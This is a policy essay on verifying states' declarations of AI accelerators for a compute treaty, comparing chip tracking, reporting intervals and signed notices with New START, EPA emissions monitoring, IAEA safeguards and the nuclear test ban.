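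A power meter measures electricity use exactly but gives only a rough estimate of anything else, such as the number of accelerators at a site. Suppose the meter at State A's first site shows 70 megawatts, and engineers allow 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of cooling. The estimate is then 50,000 accelerators. If the right allowance is 1.3 kilowatts, there are almost 54,000, and the error is larger than the 3,000 that the site adds in a month. If half the chips are idle, the estimate is far too low. Ansari also notes that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power readings.

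Software that recognises training runs has reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs in tests, but many of its alarms could still be false if training runs are a small share of all jobs. Suppose State A's sites run 1,000 large jobs a month, 50 of them training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch about 47 of the training runs but also flag about 47 of the other 950 jobs, so half of its alarms would be false. No one has yet tested the software systematically against operators who disguise their work.

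The most direct evidence about use would come from a counter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 chips already have performance counters, but engineers built them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built metering needs 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough chips have it. If development began in January 2027, that point would come between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

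Ansari finds the same mismatch throughout the taxonomy, where the mechanisms that treaty verification needs most, including on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature. But Ansari also sets a lower standard than some treaty proposals imply. Hardware that no state could defeat is probably out of reach, so the aim should be hardware that shows when someone has interfered with it, as IAEA seals do. This is encouraging for a reporting clause, because an inspectorate can ask about a broken seal.

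### Owners, users, stored chips and plans

A chip cannot report who owns it. An operator can enter an owner's name in a database for the feed to transmit, but the name is still a human declaration. Evidence of ownership comes from records like those Kondi, of the Washington research group C4ADS, used in *Covert Compute* (2026). Kondi drew on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, and to trace the owners behind a $4.6 billion chip importer. A clause that requires an owner in each row should also require the corporate records that support the name.

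The ultimate user is even harder for a machine to report, because a company can rent a chip on another continent without touching it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this a main objection to tracking, because a chip's location means little without knowing who controls it and what it is doing. The objection is sound, and it is a reason to treat location as one of several columns in a declaration. The cloud provider is the best source on users because it has billing records and identity checks, but it knows only the customer who signed up.

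Chips in storage are a large gap in automated reporting, because a chip in a crate draws no power and can't respond to pings. The inspectorate would need warehouse records or a visit. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. This is more than State A has declared in total.

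Machines do better with transfers. If a chip responds near State A's first site in May and near a landmark in another country in July, the feed shows that it has moved, even if no one declares the transfer. The feed wouldn't show who sold it or what happened in June. Location trackers can help follow the journey itself. *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put them in shipments they thought likely to be diverted. Such a tracker follows the crate, so it wouldn't detect a change of ownership if the chips stayed in the same building.

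Machines can detect planned construction only once it has begun. Satellite images can show the ground being cleared, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data center once it is running.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest thing in use to an automated feed about accelerators is a commercial product, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. In a press release of November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies that rent out AI chips. These customers would use the results in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it covers a growing number of data-center GPUs, currently over 100,000.

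That is a fifth of State A's holdings. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date and no total for its installed chips, so no one can tell what share of them the tool covers. The release also did not specify which chip generations the requirement covers or how the tool determines location.

According to Nvidia's technical introduction to the service, the operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent streams readings on power, temperature, utilisation and faults to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Once a day, or on request, the service uses remote attestation to check that each GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. The agent is open source, so operators can see what it collects.

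Fleet Intelligence supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but its signed checks work only on the last two. The H200s in Hong Kong are Hopper chips, so even if their owners plugged them in and enrolled them, the tool would report their power and temperature without cryptographic proof of identity. This may be a limit of the tool more than of the chip, since Transformer mentions a successful location demonstration on H100s, which are also Hopper chips.

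The tool is relevant to a treaty because it shows that a manufacturer can collect daily readings from many machines at many companies. But these customers all chose to install the agent, most of them to catch overheating and failing parts.

### Equipment that nobody enrolled

Fleet Intelligence reports on a machine only after someone has enrolled it, and every feed shares this limit. If State A had an undeclared eleventh site with 50,000 accelerators and did not enrol them, the feed would still match the declaration. More landmarks, more frequent pings or an accuracy of 20 metres instead of 20 miles would not reveal the site, because each check starts from a list of chips to query and the hidden ones are not on it. A feed can therefore help show that a declaration is correct, but not that it is complete.

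The inspectorate could instead get its list of chips from manufacturers rather than from the state under inspection. If manufacturers enrolled each accelerator as it left the factory, in line with Scher and Thiergart's idea of recording chips at the fabrication plant, the inspectorate would know that 550,000 had gone to State A and that 50,000 of them were sending no data. It could raise the discrepancy but not explain it, because the missing chips might be in crates, scrapped, re-exported or running in a hidden data hall.

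A factory list also has gaps, because it omits chips sold before enrolment began and chips from makers that don't take part. Huawei and Cambricon make accelerators in China, so a treaty that enrolled only US designs would closely monitor China's imports but none of its domestic production. Smuggling adds chips that are on the list but in the wrong place. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, nearly as many as State A declares. Those chips weren't enrolled in any scheme, and the smugglers would want to keep them unenrolled.

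### The dispute over chip tracking

Supporters of tracking argue mainly that it is cheap and ready. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software version would cost less than $1 million. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that policymakers could put in place in about a year. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the leading bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's own announcement two weeks later makes it hard to call tracking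 infeasible for cooperative customers. The association's description of the checks as untested is still fair when it comes to a determined state.

Dalton objects that giving the secure enclave a path to the network would open a weakness in every chip with the feature. Chip designers built the enclave to protect customers' data from everyone else. The landmark servers would also be a target. An attack that disabled them would stop thousands of compliant chips from reporting at once, and a treaty would have to specify in advance that this is not evidence of cheating.

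Foreign governments have a simpler worry, which is that the readings could go to a company or regulator in a rival state. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies having. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the leading bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, and a state that distrusted Nvidia would notice the difference. A treaty could address the worry better than export control can, by having the inspectorate or a neutral operator run the landmarks and by applying the same checks to every party.

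### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The leading bill is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 with a companion bill in the House. *Basic Problems with the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Secretary a year after enactment, rather than the 180 days in the 2025 version, to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad, so that officials could, as far as practicable, reliably check for illegal diversion.

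Newsroom America lists facility inspections and company attestations as alternatives to a ping, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. A company attestation is a firm's own assurance that its chips are where they should be, so even the bill most associated with automatic tracking would allow a human signature. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, supports the bill's aim but complains that the inspections are "periodic". An operator who knows the inspection date can move chips beforehand.

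The bill's path to passage is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to it, and Beijing objected (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compares the two versions. Dalton complains that this route has stifled debate on the tracking proposal.

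Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Three days later Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The Act therefore looks more likely to become law than it did in the autumn, but negotiators can still change or drop it.

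If the Act passes, it would produce readings only on American chips in other countries. The committee's text covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so accelerators that stay in the United States would need no mechanism. A treaty drafter therefore could not treat the readings as a national inventory.

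## How much delay periodic declarations cause and what shortens it

The usual argument for an automated feed is that instruments can report every day, while a ministry that collects figures from ten site operators might report twice a year. How much faster reporting matters depends on how out of date the signed record gets between declarations and whether a simpler method would keep it current.

### The delay formula

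Suppose a state declares its accelerators every T months and delivers each declaration L months after the closing date, which is the date the count describes. On the day the declaration arrives, the count is already L months old. The inspectorate then uses it until the next one arrives T months later, when the old count is L + T months old. The age rises steadily in between, so:

- average age of the record = L + T/2
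- worst age of the record = L + T

Multiplying the age by the number of accelerators added each month gives the number missing from the record.

If State A declares every six months and delivers each declaration a month after the count date, T is 6 and L is 1. The inspectorate's record is then four months old on average and seven months old at worst. If State A adds 30,000 accelerators a month, the record is short by 120,000 on average and 210,000 at worst. Suppose State A counts 500,000 accelerators on January 1 and delivers the figure on February 1. The next count, for July 1, arrives on August 1. On July 31 the record still shows 500,000, but State A holds 710,000, so the record omits about 30% of its accelerators even though State A has obeyed every rule.

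| Reporting rule for State A | Average shortfall | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months, delivered a month later | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| Every six months, delivered two weeks later | 105,000 | 195,000 |
| Every three months, delivered a month later | 75,000 | 120,000 |
| Every month, delivered a month later | 45,000 | 60,000 |
| Signed notice within five days of each change | 5,000 or less | 5,000 |
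| Daily feed | 500 | 1,000 |

Cutting a month from the filing delay L lowers both the average and the worst age of the data by a month, while cutting a month from the reporting period T lowers the average by only half a month. But L is usually short already. Half-yearly reports in the US validated end-user programme were due 15 days after each period closed, yet their data could still be six and a half months old by the time the next report was due.

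### Prompt notices

The largest improvement in the table comes from signed notices. State A adds about 1,000 accelerators a day, so if it has to send an attested update within five days of each change, the record is never more than about 5,000 short. That removes almost 98% of the worst-case gap without any feed. Replacing the notices with a daily feed would reduce the gap by another 4,000 accelerators, or 2% of its original size.

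The extra paperwork would be modest. If each of the ten sites took one delivery of 3,000 accelerators a month, State A would send ten notices a month.

These figures assume that accelerators arrive evenly. If all ten deliveries came on the same day, the record would be 30,000 short for up to five days under the notice rule and for up to one day with a feed. A drafter concerned about such jumps could require notice before a large delivery, since the buyer normally knows the date.

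A feed can also be slower than a notice, because it misses accelerators that are still in crates. If installation takes three weeks, the feed's count is about 21,000 accelerators below the true total, whereas State A could report each delivery on arrival.

### When the remaining delay matters

Suppose the treaty forbids training runs of more than 10^27 operations, and each accelerator sustains 10^15 operations a second. A run's duration is its number of operations divided by the combined speed of the accelerators.

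| Accelerators | Time to complete 10^27 operations |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 23 days |
| 210,000 | 55 days |
| 120,000 | 96 days |
| 50,000 | 231 days |
| 5,000 | about 6 years |
| 1,000 | about 32 years |

The 120,000 accelerators that are missing on average from State A's half-yearly record could therefore finish a forbidden run in about 96 days. State A could also start before that many had accumulated. If it used every new accelerator on arrival, those delivered since the closing date would reach 10^27 operations by about day 152, before the next declaration arrived on about day 210. With five-day notices, the few thousand unreported accelerators would need years to finish the same run.

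The same table shows that the 500,000 declared accelerators could finish the training run in 23 days, no matter how current the count is. A more current count therefore does little to enforce a training limit unless inspectors also check what the declared accelerators are doing, for instance by the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe. If they do, the unlisted accelerators become the easy place to train, so a stale record matters.

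If holdings were capped at one million accelerators, State A could exceed the cap by up to 210,000 before a half-yearly declaration revealed the breach. With five-day notices, the excess could reach 5,000, or half a percent of the cap, and no government is likely to start a dispute over that amount.

### Construction

Declarations can reveal a new site before it opens, because a large data center usually takes more than a year to build, although converting an existing building can be quicker. If State A decided on an eleventh site the day after a closing date, and construction took 15 months, even the half-yearly declaration would report the site seven months after the decision, eight months before it opened. A notice within a month of the decision would give at least 14 months' warning. A feed would register nothing until the first accelerators were running.

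For a construction notice, the event the deadline is counted from matters much more than whether the deadline is five days or thirty. The IAEA counts from the decision to build, which is a good model. Drafters should probably set a short deadline for deliveries and a longer one, counted from an early event, for new sites.

### How nuclear safeguards set their intervals

Nuclear inspectors also had to decide how much delay they could tolerate. The IAEA estimated how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon. Its 2001 safeguards glossary defines this "conversion time" as the time needed to turn a given form of material into the finished metal components of a bomb, excluding transport and final assembly. The glossary also gives a detection goal for each category of material, which is the target maximum time between a diversion and its discovery. Inspectors used these goals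 to decide how often to visit.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | one month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | one month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | one year |

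The IAEA bases its conversion times on pessimistic assumptions. Unless it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities, it assumes that the state already has secret conversion plants, has tested the process with substitute materials, and has made all the non-nuclear parts. It may set longer detection goals for states where it has reached that conclusion.

Even so, the goals are looser than the conversion times suggest. The goal for plutonium metal is a month, three or four times as long as the conversion takes, so a state could finish its components before the next inspection, and other governments would also need time to react. The IAEA was presumably balancing the risk against the cost of visiting more often.

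Specialists have never fully agreed on that balance. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, described a wide range of opinion on how to define timeliness, how much of it safeguards needed, and whether the effort would be better spent on detecting smaller diversions. The size of a diversion matters because each goal sets a quantity as well as a time. The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that a bomb could be made, is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes an earlier proposal to cut both by a factor of about eight. If the lower figures are right, an inspection done on time could still miss enough material for a bomb.

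The IAEA has since moved away from uniform intervals. The glossary's current edition, IAEA (2022), keeps the same conversion times, but its discussion of safeguards concepts no longer lists the three goals. Inspectors instead set targets for each state, based on six factors that include its nuclear industry and how well it cooperates. This makes sense for an agency with decades of experience in each country. Rival AI powers would probably not accept different intervals at the start, because any power inspected more often would ask why.

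### A conversion time for compute

The equivalent for compute is the time a state would need to turn diverted accelerators into a model that the treaty forbids. The parties would have to choose the size of the forbidden run and the smallest diversion they insist on catching. With a limit of 10^27 operations and a diversion of 50,000 accelerators, all of those at one of State A's sites, the conversion time is 231 days. A check that could come seven months after the diversion would leave about three weeks to respond. With 100,000 accelerators, the conversion time is 116 days, and the same check could come three months after the model was finished. Monthly checks would be frequent enough in both cases.

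The IAEA applies its detection goals to inspections, not to states' own reports, and a compute treaty should do the same. Five-day notices keep an honest state's record current, but a government that moves 50,000 accelerators into a hidden hall will not report the move, so inspectors or instruments have to discover it. A daily feed helps here because accelerators already enrolled in it would stop responding the next day, although frequent readings also bring more false alarms.

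The nuclear table has not changed in two decades, but one for compute would soon be out of date, because AI chips get faster and better algorithms reduce the operations needed to train a model of given ability. If chips doubled in speed, the 231 days would become 116. If algorithms also halved the operations needed, it would become 58. The treaty should therefore contain the method of calculation and let a technical body update the numbers, perhaps every year.

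This approach only works for training. A state that already has a dangerous model could start running it on newly diverted accelerators within hours, and no schedule of declarations or inspections would be quick enough.

### New START's two reporting speeds

The United States and Russia combined periodic and prompt reporting under New START, which took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. START I, the treaty it replaced, already required new data after each six-month period and notice within five days of an event that changed the data, according to a treaty summary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

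New START kept both periodic data exchanges and notices of changes between them. Each side gave figures for March 1 and September 1 and delivered them about a month later, so T was 6 months and L was about 1 month, as in the State A example. Between exchanges, each side had five days to report a change in the data. A U.S. Department of Defense form for these notices has fields for the type of item, its location, its unique identifier, the change in number, the new total and the date of the change.

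A form like this would need almost no changes to work for an attested update on accelerators. The new total is especially useful because it lets the inspectorate detect a lost notice. If State A's first site last reported 50,000 accelerators, and its next notice reports 900 more and a total of 51,400, the inspectorate knows it missed an increase of 500.

By February 1, 2023, the two countries had exchanged 25,449 notifications and carried out 328 on-site inspections, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2023). That is about six notifications a day over twelve years, including advance notices of missile launches. State A's ten notices a month would be a much lighter load.

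The notices also continued for a while after both sides halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* counted 23,609 notifications by April 7, 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Another 1,840 followed by the next February, again about six a day. But without inspectors, each side had to check the other's notices by satellite and other intelligence.

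If no event notice arrives, either nothing has changed or the state has stopped reporting. Two nuclear powers that together sent six notices a day could hardly stop without attracting attention, but a smaller AI power that received one shipment a quarter could. A half-yearly declaration resolves the ambiguity because it is due whether or not anything has changed, and it also corrects any errors that have built up in the running total. A compute treaty should therefore keep it even if the notices work well.

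### Suspension and expiry

New START's reporting broke down in stages. In August 2022 Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection, arguing that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. In January 2023 the US State Department found that Russia was not complying with the treaty. On February 21 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, though the foreign ministry promised to respect the numerical limits and to keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches. The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

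Washington then confirmed that Russia would not send the data due on March 30, and withheld its own (U.S. State Department, 2023). In June it also stopped its day-to-day notifications. It described both steps as reversible countermeasures meant to bring Russia back into compliance. But the U.S. State Department (2025) reported in January 2025 that Russia was still failing to provide notifications and data updates.

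Russia's last declared figures were for September 1, 2022, and listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. They were 41 months old when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The formula's worst case of seven months holds only while both sides keep reporting. If State A's last declaration were 41 months old, it would omit 1.23 million accelerators added since then at the state's rate of growth.

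The loss of data made it harder to tell whether Russia was keeping to the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) quotes the US compliance report for 2024, which found that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of that year. The finding was based on US intelligence. A current declaration and one or two inspections might have settled the question.

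An automated feed would probably not have prevented any of this. Russia left for political reasons, above all US support for Ukraine, and a government that stops its officials from sending notices can also disconnect the instruments on its territory. A feed would have shown the break within a day, but it wasn't needed for that because Putin announced the break on television.

Putin had offered in September 2025 to respect the main limits for another year, without verification. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), President Trump declined and called for a new treaty. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*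 (2026), so nothing has replaced the half-yearly data or the five-day notices.

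## What other regimes kept signed after they automated reporting

Officials sent every New START notice, so the treaty can't show what happens to signatures once reporting is automated. Other regimes have automated much more. The table compares four of them by what they automated, what people still sign or decide, who those people are, and what their signature or decision covers.

| Regime | What is automated | What people still sign or decide | Who | What it covers |
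|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Acid Rain Program | Hourly measurement of emissions | A certification with every submission | A representative of the plant's owners | That the data are true and complete, as far as the signer knows |
| Nuclear safeguards | Images, seal records, some measurements | Accounting reports and annual declarations | The state | Nuclear material, facilities, research and plans |
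| Nuclear test ban | Detection and location of events | A judgement on each suspicious event | Each government | Whether the event was a nuclear explosion |
| EU value-added tax, from 2030 | Reports of single cross-border sales | The periodic tax return | The business | The tax due for the period |

### The US Acid Rain Program

Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 the US Congress capped their total emissions and required them to hold an allowance for every ton they emit. Owners can buy and sell allowances, so they could save money by under-reporting. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, therefore requires most plants to measure emissions continuously. Instruments in the chimney record the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas, and the plant's computer converts the readings into hourly figures.

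Of the four regimes, this is the closest to a feed from declared data centers, because fixed instruments at known sites measure a quantity that counts toward a limit. According to EPA's *Emission Controls and Monitoring* (2024), only 16.4% of the units in a newer sulphur dioxide programme had chimney instruments in 2023, but those measured 99% of the emissions. Every coal-fired unit had them, while units that burn gas or oil can usually measure their fuel instead. A compute treaty could likewise require instruments only at the largest sites and accept ordinary counts from the rest.

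Plants take measurements every hour but report them quarterly. The rule, as reprinted by the compliance-guide publisher J. J. Keller (2023), requires plants to send each quarter's hourly data within 30 days of the quarter's end. Since 2001, plants' computers have normally sent the data directly to the EPA's, but a reading from January 1 can still arrive as late as April 30. That delay is acceptable for a limit that applies to a whole year, but it shows that automating a measurement doesn't by itself make reporting prompt.

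A "designated representative", who acts for all the plant's owners and operators, must sign each submission. *§ 72.21 Submissions*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires two statements, word for word. In the first, the representative states that they have authority to submit on behalf of the owners and operators. In the second, they certify under penalty of law that they have personally examined the information and questioned the people responsible for it, and that it is "to the best of my knowledge and belief true, accurate, and complete". However accurate the readings, the EPA may accept or act on a submission only if it carries this certification. J. J. Keller's *General Provisions* (2023) confirms that the requirement applies to everything filed under the monitoring rules.

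No one can personally vouch for the readings from a quarter's roughly 2,200 hours, so the signature mainly covers the work around the instruments. With each quarterly report, the representative must also certify whether the plant recorded the data by the required procedures, including the quality checks, and affirm that the formulas in the report match current operating conditions. If State A's official signed a feed on this model, the signature would mean the official had asked the site operators whether every instrument was working and whether the formula that converts megawatts into accelerators still held.

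Each plant keeps a monitoring plan that describes its instruments and calculations. Under eCFR's *§ 75.62 Monitoring plan submittals*, a paper version of the plan needs a signed cover letter and an electronic version doesn't, but the designated representative, who signs for the plant, still has to submit both.

### Penalties with and without a signature

A plant that emits more than its allowances cover owes a fixed sum per excess ton, "without demand" from the EPA, under the rules in J. J. Keller's *Part 77 Excess Emissions* (2025). The 2026 rate is $5,200, according to the Federal Register (2025). A plant that emitted 10,100 tons with allowances for 10,000 would owe $520,000 and forfeit 100 allowances. The penalty depends on the measured tons, and the EPA doesn't have to prove that anyone lied.

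Lying is a separate offence. EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Clean Air Act* lists a maximum of two years in prison for knowingly making a false statement, or leaving out material information, in a required document. Tampering with a monitoring device or knowingly failing to file a required notice carries the same maximum. A second conviction doubles the penalty.

The tampering offence weakens the case for signatures somewhat, because a prosecutor can punish someone who interferes with a monitor even if nobody signed the data. But the certification also covers falsehoods that involve no tampering, such as an outdated formula or a chimney with no monitor, and makes one person responsible for asking about them.

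A treaty could copy the penalty for exceeding a limit more easily than the penalty for lying. For example, State A could agree in advance to lose the right to import one accelerator for each one it held above a cap. But no inspectorate could imprison State A's official for signing a false declaration, so the signer might face no penalty, and the state would lose only its reputation and whatever the other parties agreed to withhold.

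### New plants and shutdowns

The EPA also relies on people to tell it which plants exist. According to the agency's *Summary of Part 75 Administrative Processes*, a new unit's owners must name a representative at least 24 months before commercial operation starts, give the planned start date at least 45 days ahead, and confirm the actual date within seven days after it. They generally have 180 days from the unit's start to install and test its monitors.

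People also have to explain why a unit has stopped sending data. Owners who put a unit into long-term storage notify the EPA, then stop filing quarterly reports for it until it runs again. The notice lets the EPA distinguish a closed plant from a broken monitor. State A would need to send the same kind of notice when it switched off an old data hall, because the feed alone would show only that 3,000 accelerators had stopped responding.

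### How the EPA fills in missing hours

If a plant could leave hours blank when its emissions monitors fail, it would have a reason to let them fail on its dirtiest days. Under eCFR's *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, the plant's own software fills each gap with a substitute value. The substitute becomes less favourable to the plant as the share of operating hours with valid data falls.

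Suppose a monitor fails for ten hours. It recorded 400 parts per million in the hour before the gap and 420 in the hour after. Over the previous 720 hours of valid data, the highest reading was 640, and 95% of readings were at or below 520. The fuel could produce 2,000 at most.

| Monitor availability | Substitute for each missing hour | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after | 410 |
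| 90% to just under 95% | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher | 520 |
| 80% to just under 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | 640 |
| Below 80% | The maximum the plant could emit | 2,000 |

Long gaps are filled with higher values. If an outage lasts more than 24 hours, a plant with even the most reliable monitor has to report the 90th percentile of its past readings, or the average of the readings before and after the gap if that is higher. For plants that use equipment to remove sulphur dioxide, the designated representative also has to certify that the substitute values don't systematically understate emissions, so the signature covers those values too.

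Under eCFR's *Subpart A—General*, a unit that was shut down on the deadline for testing its monitors also has to report the highest values it could emit, or use another approved method, from when it restarts until the monitors pass.

The EPA reports that more than 99% of the hourly data are quality-assured measurements and less than 1% are calculated substitutes. The rule is probably part of the reason, but the EPA also requires regular instrument tests and audits the data, and nobody has run the programme without the rule for comparison.

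A compute treaty could borrow the principle that unexplained gaps count against the reporting party. If State A's first site had power and space for 80,000 accelerators, the inspectorate could count 80,000 toward the cap instead of the usual 50,000 whenever the site's feed failed too often. This works only when a state is near its cap. If the feeds from all ten of State A's sites failed too often and each site counted as 80,000, the total would be 800,000, and State A would lose nothing under a cap of one million. The rule also has little force in a treaty that requires states to declare their accelerators but doesn't limit them, because a higher count would have no consequence.

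The substitute figure would also apply only to the calculation under the cap. State A's official couldn't honestly sign a declaration that the first site held 80,000 accelerators just because the meter had failed, so the declaration would still need a real count.

### Cameras and state reports in nuclear safeguards

In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA uses instruments alongside state reports. Its inspectors install cameras in plants and put seals on containers, including electronic seals that record the time whenever someone opens them. Unattended monitoring systems measure nuclear material automatically when no inspector is present. Where the state and the IAEA have arranged it, the equipment sends its data to the agency's offices. Article 14 of the Model Additional Protocol requires states that accept the Protocol to permit this, including transmission without an inspector present.

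Power stations own the monitors that measure their emissions, but in a nuclear plant the inspectorate usually owns the cameras and seals. Inspectorate ownership would also suit a compute treaty, because a government that distrusted another state would also distrust a meter that state owned and calibrated.

None of this equipment has ended state reporting. Under the standard safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published in 1972, a state reports each change in its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened, and sends a complete listing after each physical stocktaking. States that have accepted the Additional Protocol also submit annual declarations. The state reports what a container holds and where the material came from, while the cameras can show that nobody has opened it since the last visit.

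To verify an inventory, nuclear inspectors start from the plant operator's list of items, reconcile it with the state's listing, and then check the items themselves. EU fisheries authorities similarly cross-check catch reports against vessel tracking. Instruments make some visits unnecessary. Some reactors now run for about 18 months between refuellings, and inspectors can't look inside the core while it is running. They rely on a seal and the operator's list until the core next opens, and then they check the fuel.

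The state's report also has to show where its numbers come from. For each batch of nuclear material, the state enters a code showing whether the figure was measured at the plant, measured at another plant, taken from an earlier measurement at the same plant, or copied from a label that another plant attached. Compute declarations could easily use a similar code. State A could mark whether the 50,000 accelerators at its first site responded to the feed, whether staff counted them by hand, or whether the ministry copied the figure from a supplier's invoice. Inspectors could then visit the sites with the weakest evidence first.

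In the EU, nuclear safeguards reporting has become more electronic, but the same people still have to make the reports. A recital in an EU regulation on nuclear safeguards, reprinted by Lexaris, calls for electronic submission of reports and declarations as part of a wider digital strategy.

Keeping signed reports alongside automated monitoring doesn't guarantee that one will survive the loss of the other. Iran had already removed some of the IAEA's monitoring equipment before the military attacks of 2025. After the attacks, the IAEA (2025) recorded that it had received no accounting reports on any safeguarded facility in the country and had lost access to many of those facilities.

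### Mailbox declarations

Inspectors also use "mailbox" declarations, which are faster than state reports but still depend on a person. Each day the plant operator enters the plant's status, including receipts, production and shipments, into a secure system. Like letters in a mailbox, the entries can't be taken back or altered. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) says inspectors had by then used these declarations for about two decades at some plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, such as fuel-fabrication plants.

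The method has three parts:

1. The operator declares each delivery soon after it arrives, before knowing whether anyone will check it.
2. The operator leaves the delivered items in place for an agreed time.
3. Inspectors arrive at random times, at short notice, open the mailbox and compare the entries with what they find.

A mailbox requires the operator to commit to a figure while inspectors can still check it. The entry already exists when inspectors announce a visit, whereas without a mailbox the operator could change the records before they arrive.

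The same method could work at State A's first site. Suppose 3,000 accelerators arrive there once a month, and the operator enters their serial numbers the same day and leaves the chips in the loading area for three days. If inspectors make one surprise visit a month, it has a 3 in 30, or 10%, chance of falling within those three days. An operator who falsifies one delivery will probably not be caught, but if the operator falsifies all twelve in a year, there is a 72% chance that inspectors will check at least one. A longer holding time would raise these chances but keep expensive chips idle for longer.

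The scheme in Boyer and colleagues covers uranium enrichment plants. It combines the mailbox with video surveillance and surprise visits to detect enrichment that an operator hides at a declared plant. Like the accelerator feed, the scheme starts from a list of known sites, so a secret plant would have no mailbox.

Mailbox entries come from the plant operator and don't replace the state's accounting reports. A compute treaty could use the same arrangement, with daily entries from site operators and a slower attestation from the state. The operators' entries would also include chips in crates, which automated feeds can't count. If an entry turned out to be false, the state could blame the operator, so the treaty would have to make the state responsible for the operators' entries as well.

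### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, relies more heavily on automatic sensors than any other arms-control agreement. It provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories worldwide. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The treaty has not entered into force because several of the 44 states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Most of the stations operate anyway and send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna.

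The Centre processes the data automatically, has human analysts review the results, and sends lists of events to the member states. Paragraph 18 of Part I of the treaty's Protocol leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the states. If a government asks for help, the Centre will analyse a particular event at no cost, but the government still decides what the event was.

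In August 1997 seismic stations recorded a small event near Russia's Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya, and some US officials suspected a nuclear test. That autumn a panel of outside experts convened by the CIA concluded that the event was not nuclear and had occurred under the sea, well away from the test site. The sensors had detected the event immediately, but analysts took months to determine what it was. An automatic system authorized to declare violations could have declared one based on the first, mistaken location.

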